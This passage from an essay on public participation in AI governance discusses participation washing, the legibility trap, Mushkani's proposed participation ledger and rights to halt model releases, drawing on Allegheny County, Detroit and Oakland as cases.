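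Hospitals want software that transcribes what doctors and patients say. Patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and use them to train a shared speech model. Black midwives could help identify the risks in maternity care that testers should look for. Each hospital and its patients would then decide whether to use the software, without having to repeat the basic tests.

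In journalism, writers and publishers could combine their copyright claims through a body such as the NewsGuild, an American media union. Together they could demand that developers remove their work from training data or pay for it, which few could afford to do alone. In finance, customers could report card payments that fraud-detection software wrongly declined. Working groups would look for patterns of discrimination in the reports and issue guidance through the payment card industry's existing standards council.

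These ideas are sensible, and the people involved would be well informed, but most of the ideas would leave the base model as it was. The patient organisations could add recordings to their own speech model, but they could not inspect the original corpus or change its filters. Suresh and colleagues accept that an adapted model inherits the base model's limitations, including its biases. If the developer's filters had removed most writing in a dialect, further training might only partly make up for the loss.

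The journalists could influence what the corpus contains because copyright law gives them a claim against the developer, but they could only withdraw or license their own articles. They would have no say in how much of the corpus should be news, or in which other sources the developer used to replace their articles.

The middle layer helps even less with capability limits. A hospital can block dangerous requests in its own software, but somebody who wants help with a weapon can use a different application or use the base model directly. The extra layer also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If the transcription software invented a dose, the developer, the patient organisations and the hospital could each blame the others. Suresh and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

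### Participation for appearance

Critics use the term "participation washing" for involving people to make a decision look legitimate without letting them affect it. Two of the practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed used the term, and one described the attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Sending staff back for a different answer is a clear example, because the company had already decided which answer it would accept.

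Pandey and Saxena argue that this can happen even when everybody means well. Institutions record what people tell them in formats they can process, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports. A request to change a setting fits these formats easily, but a demand not to build the system at all doesn't, so it tends to disappear from the record. The institution can then truthfully report that it consulted people, even though it has lost the objection that would have constrained it most. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify what they govern.

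Researchers examined 22 documents about how public agencies in three American places use AI and surveillance technology. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores families when somebody reports suspected child maltreatment. The county cited six meetings about the project as evidence of community engagement. Its evaluators listed staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge among those consulted, but none of the documents list the families whose data the software uses as participants. The official documents also don't record the objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of danger, even as something the county considered and rejected.

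In 2020, opponents of facial recognition told Detroit's city council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The city renewed its contract for the technology, and one councillor explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. An ordinance the following year required a public hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define.

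The evidence has weaknesses. Pandey and Saxena picked the three cases to illustrate different parts of their theory, and their account of the Detroit debate comes from a radio station's report, not official minutes. A council may also understand an objection and still vote against it. It is hard to tell what would count against the theory, because Pandey and Saxena treat even the relative success of their third case, Oakland in California, as support for it.

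Still, the warning fits what AI companies have done. OpenAI's participants could rank four answers, but they could not use the ranking to say "do not build this model" or "do not train it on my work". They could have written this in the explanation, but such objections were of no use in a project for editing the Model Spec. Any organiser has to sort 1,000 people's comments somehow, but publishing the original comments, as OpenAI did, at least allows others to look for objections that the company ignored.

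### Keeping a record and paying people

Companies would find it harder to consult people just for appearance if they had to show what each contribution changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" for this purpose. Suppose a city uses AI to draw possible street designs, and residents point out that the pictures lack continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would show what their comment changed.

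1. Staff record the complaint, along with how they recruited and paid the people who made it, and what those people agreed to.
2. Whoever fixes the problem records the change and links it to the complaint.
3. Staff write a test, such as a set of requests and a scoring guide, and run it before and after the change.
4. They run the same test on every later version of the software.
5. If a later version fails, a representative of the community can issue a "capability voucher" to pause the feature until it passes.

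People can also earn "participation credits" when a test they contributed catches a fault, and the organisation can turn these into payment.

With such a ledger, OpenAI's participants could have seen which of their rankings led to the clarification on political content, and anyone could have checked whether the next model followed it. The ledger would be harder to use for training data. A short test may not detect any effect from a small change to a corpus, so the developer might have to train a trial model to see whether there is one.

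Nobody has yet tried the ledger in a working system. Mushkani has only checked that sample entries fit the format. But a review of documents from four urban AI projects suggests a need for it, since three projects did not specify terms for paying participants, and none fully recorded how people's contributions led to changes.

The ledger binds only organisations that adopt it. A city could pause its own use of a commercial model but could not make the developer withdraw it elsewhere. Pandey and Saxena's warning also applies, because staff can write a test for missing wheelchair paths but cannot write one for the view that software should not design streets. Mushkani accepts that an organisation could fill in every field of the ledger without sharing any power, and that detailed records could expose people who criticise the organisation.

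Paying participants partly addresses the concern about exploitation and lets people take part who cannot afford to lose a day's work. But it does not give them influence. Workers who rate models' answers are already paid, and they have no say over how the company uses their ratings. Credits could also encourage people to submit many poor tests, so someone would have to check their quality.

### Reasons for refusal and a right to halt

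When a company publishes its reasons for refusing a proposal, critics can respond to them. OpenAI refused a proposal to allow tailored political content because it could be used for mass targeting, so a campaign group could reply that a cap on the number of messages would reduce that risk enough. The reply would carry more weight if OpenAI had to respond by a fixed date and explain its reasons to the original participants.

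L2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale goes a step further by leaving the company only a veto, so it could no longer reject a proposal simply by doing nothing. The company would still give up fairly little, at least for a model's everyday behaviour, because it would have the final say.

A right to halt is a much bigger power. Under Oakland's law on surveillance technology, the city council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves a new technology, but the commission cannot veto a purchase. Community groups had campaigned for these oversight powers, and a local privacy coalition wrote guidance that the city incorporated into its official principles.

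Even this has not worked smoothly. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to provide documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to pursue the matter.

Outsiders with a right to halt an AI model's release would face the same problems. They would need the results of the company's safety tests, paid staff who could understand them, and a court or regulator to enforce the decision. They would also need a narrow definition of the emergencies in which the developer could override them. If a developer could write its own exception, as the Detroit police in effect did, it might decide that a rival's new model justified releasing its own.

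A halt is less suitable for disputes about training data. Stopping a training run because the corpus contains too little Welsh would be an expensive way to correct a limited harm.

### Who can make a company accept it?

A company can refuse all these remedies unless somebody can force it to accept them. Pandey and Saxena note that participatory design, the practice of involving people in designing the technology they will use, began partly in Scandinavian workplaces with strong trade unions. One early project, UTOPIA, produced a legal agreement backed by the unions' authority, so the workers' power did not depend on their employer inviting them to take part.

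Few of the people AI developers consult have anything similar. Copyright holders can sue, which is why the journalism example affects the model more deeply than the medical one. Regulators can make participation a condition of selling a product. Most of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted a larger role for regulation. Two suggested borrowing from US medical device rules, which they said require patient involvement. Another expected companies to look for ways around any such rule.

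Companies sometimes voluntarily give an outside body a binding say. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, but restoring one post costs Meta very little. If such a body stopped a new model, the developer could lose months of revenue and its lead over competitors.
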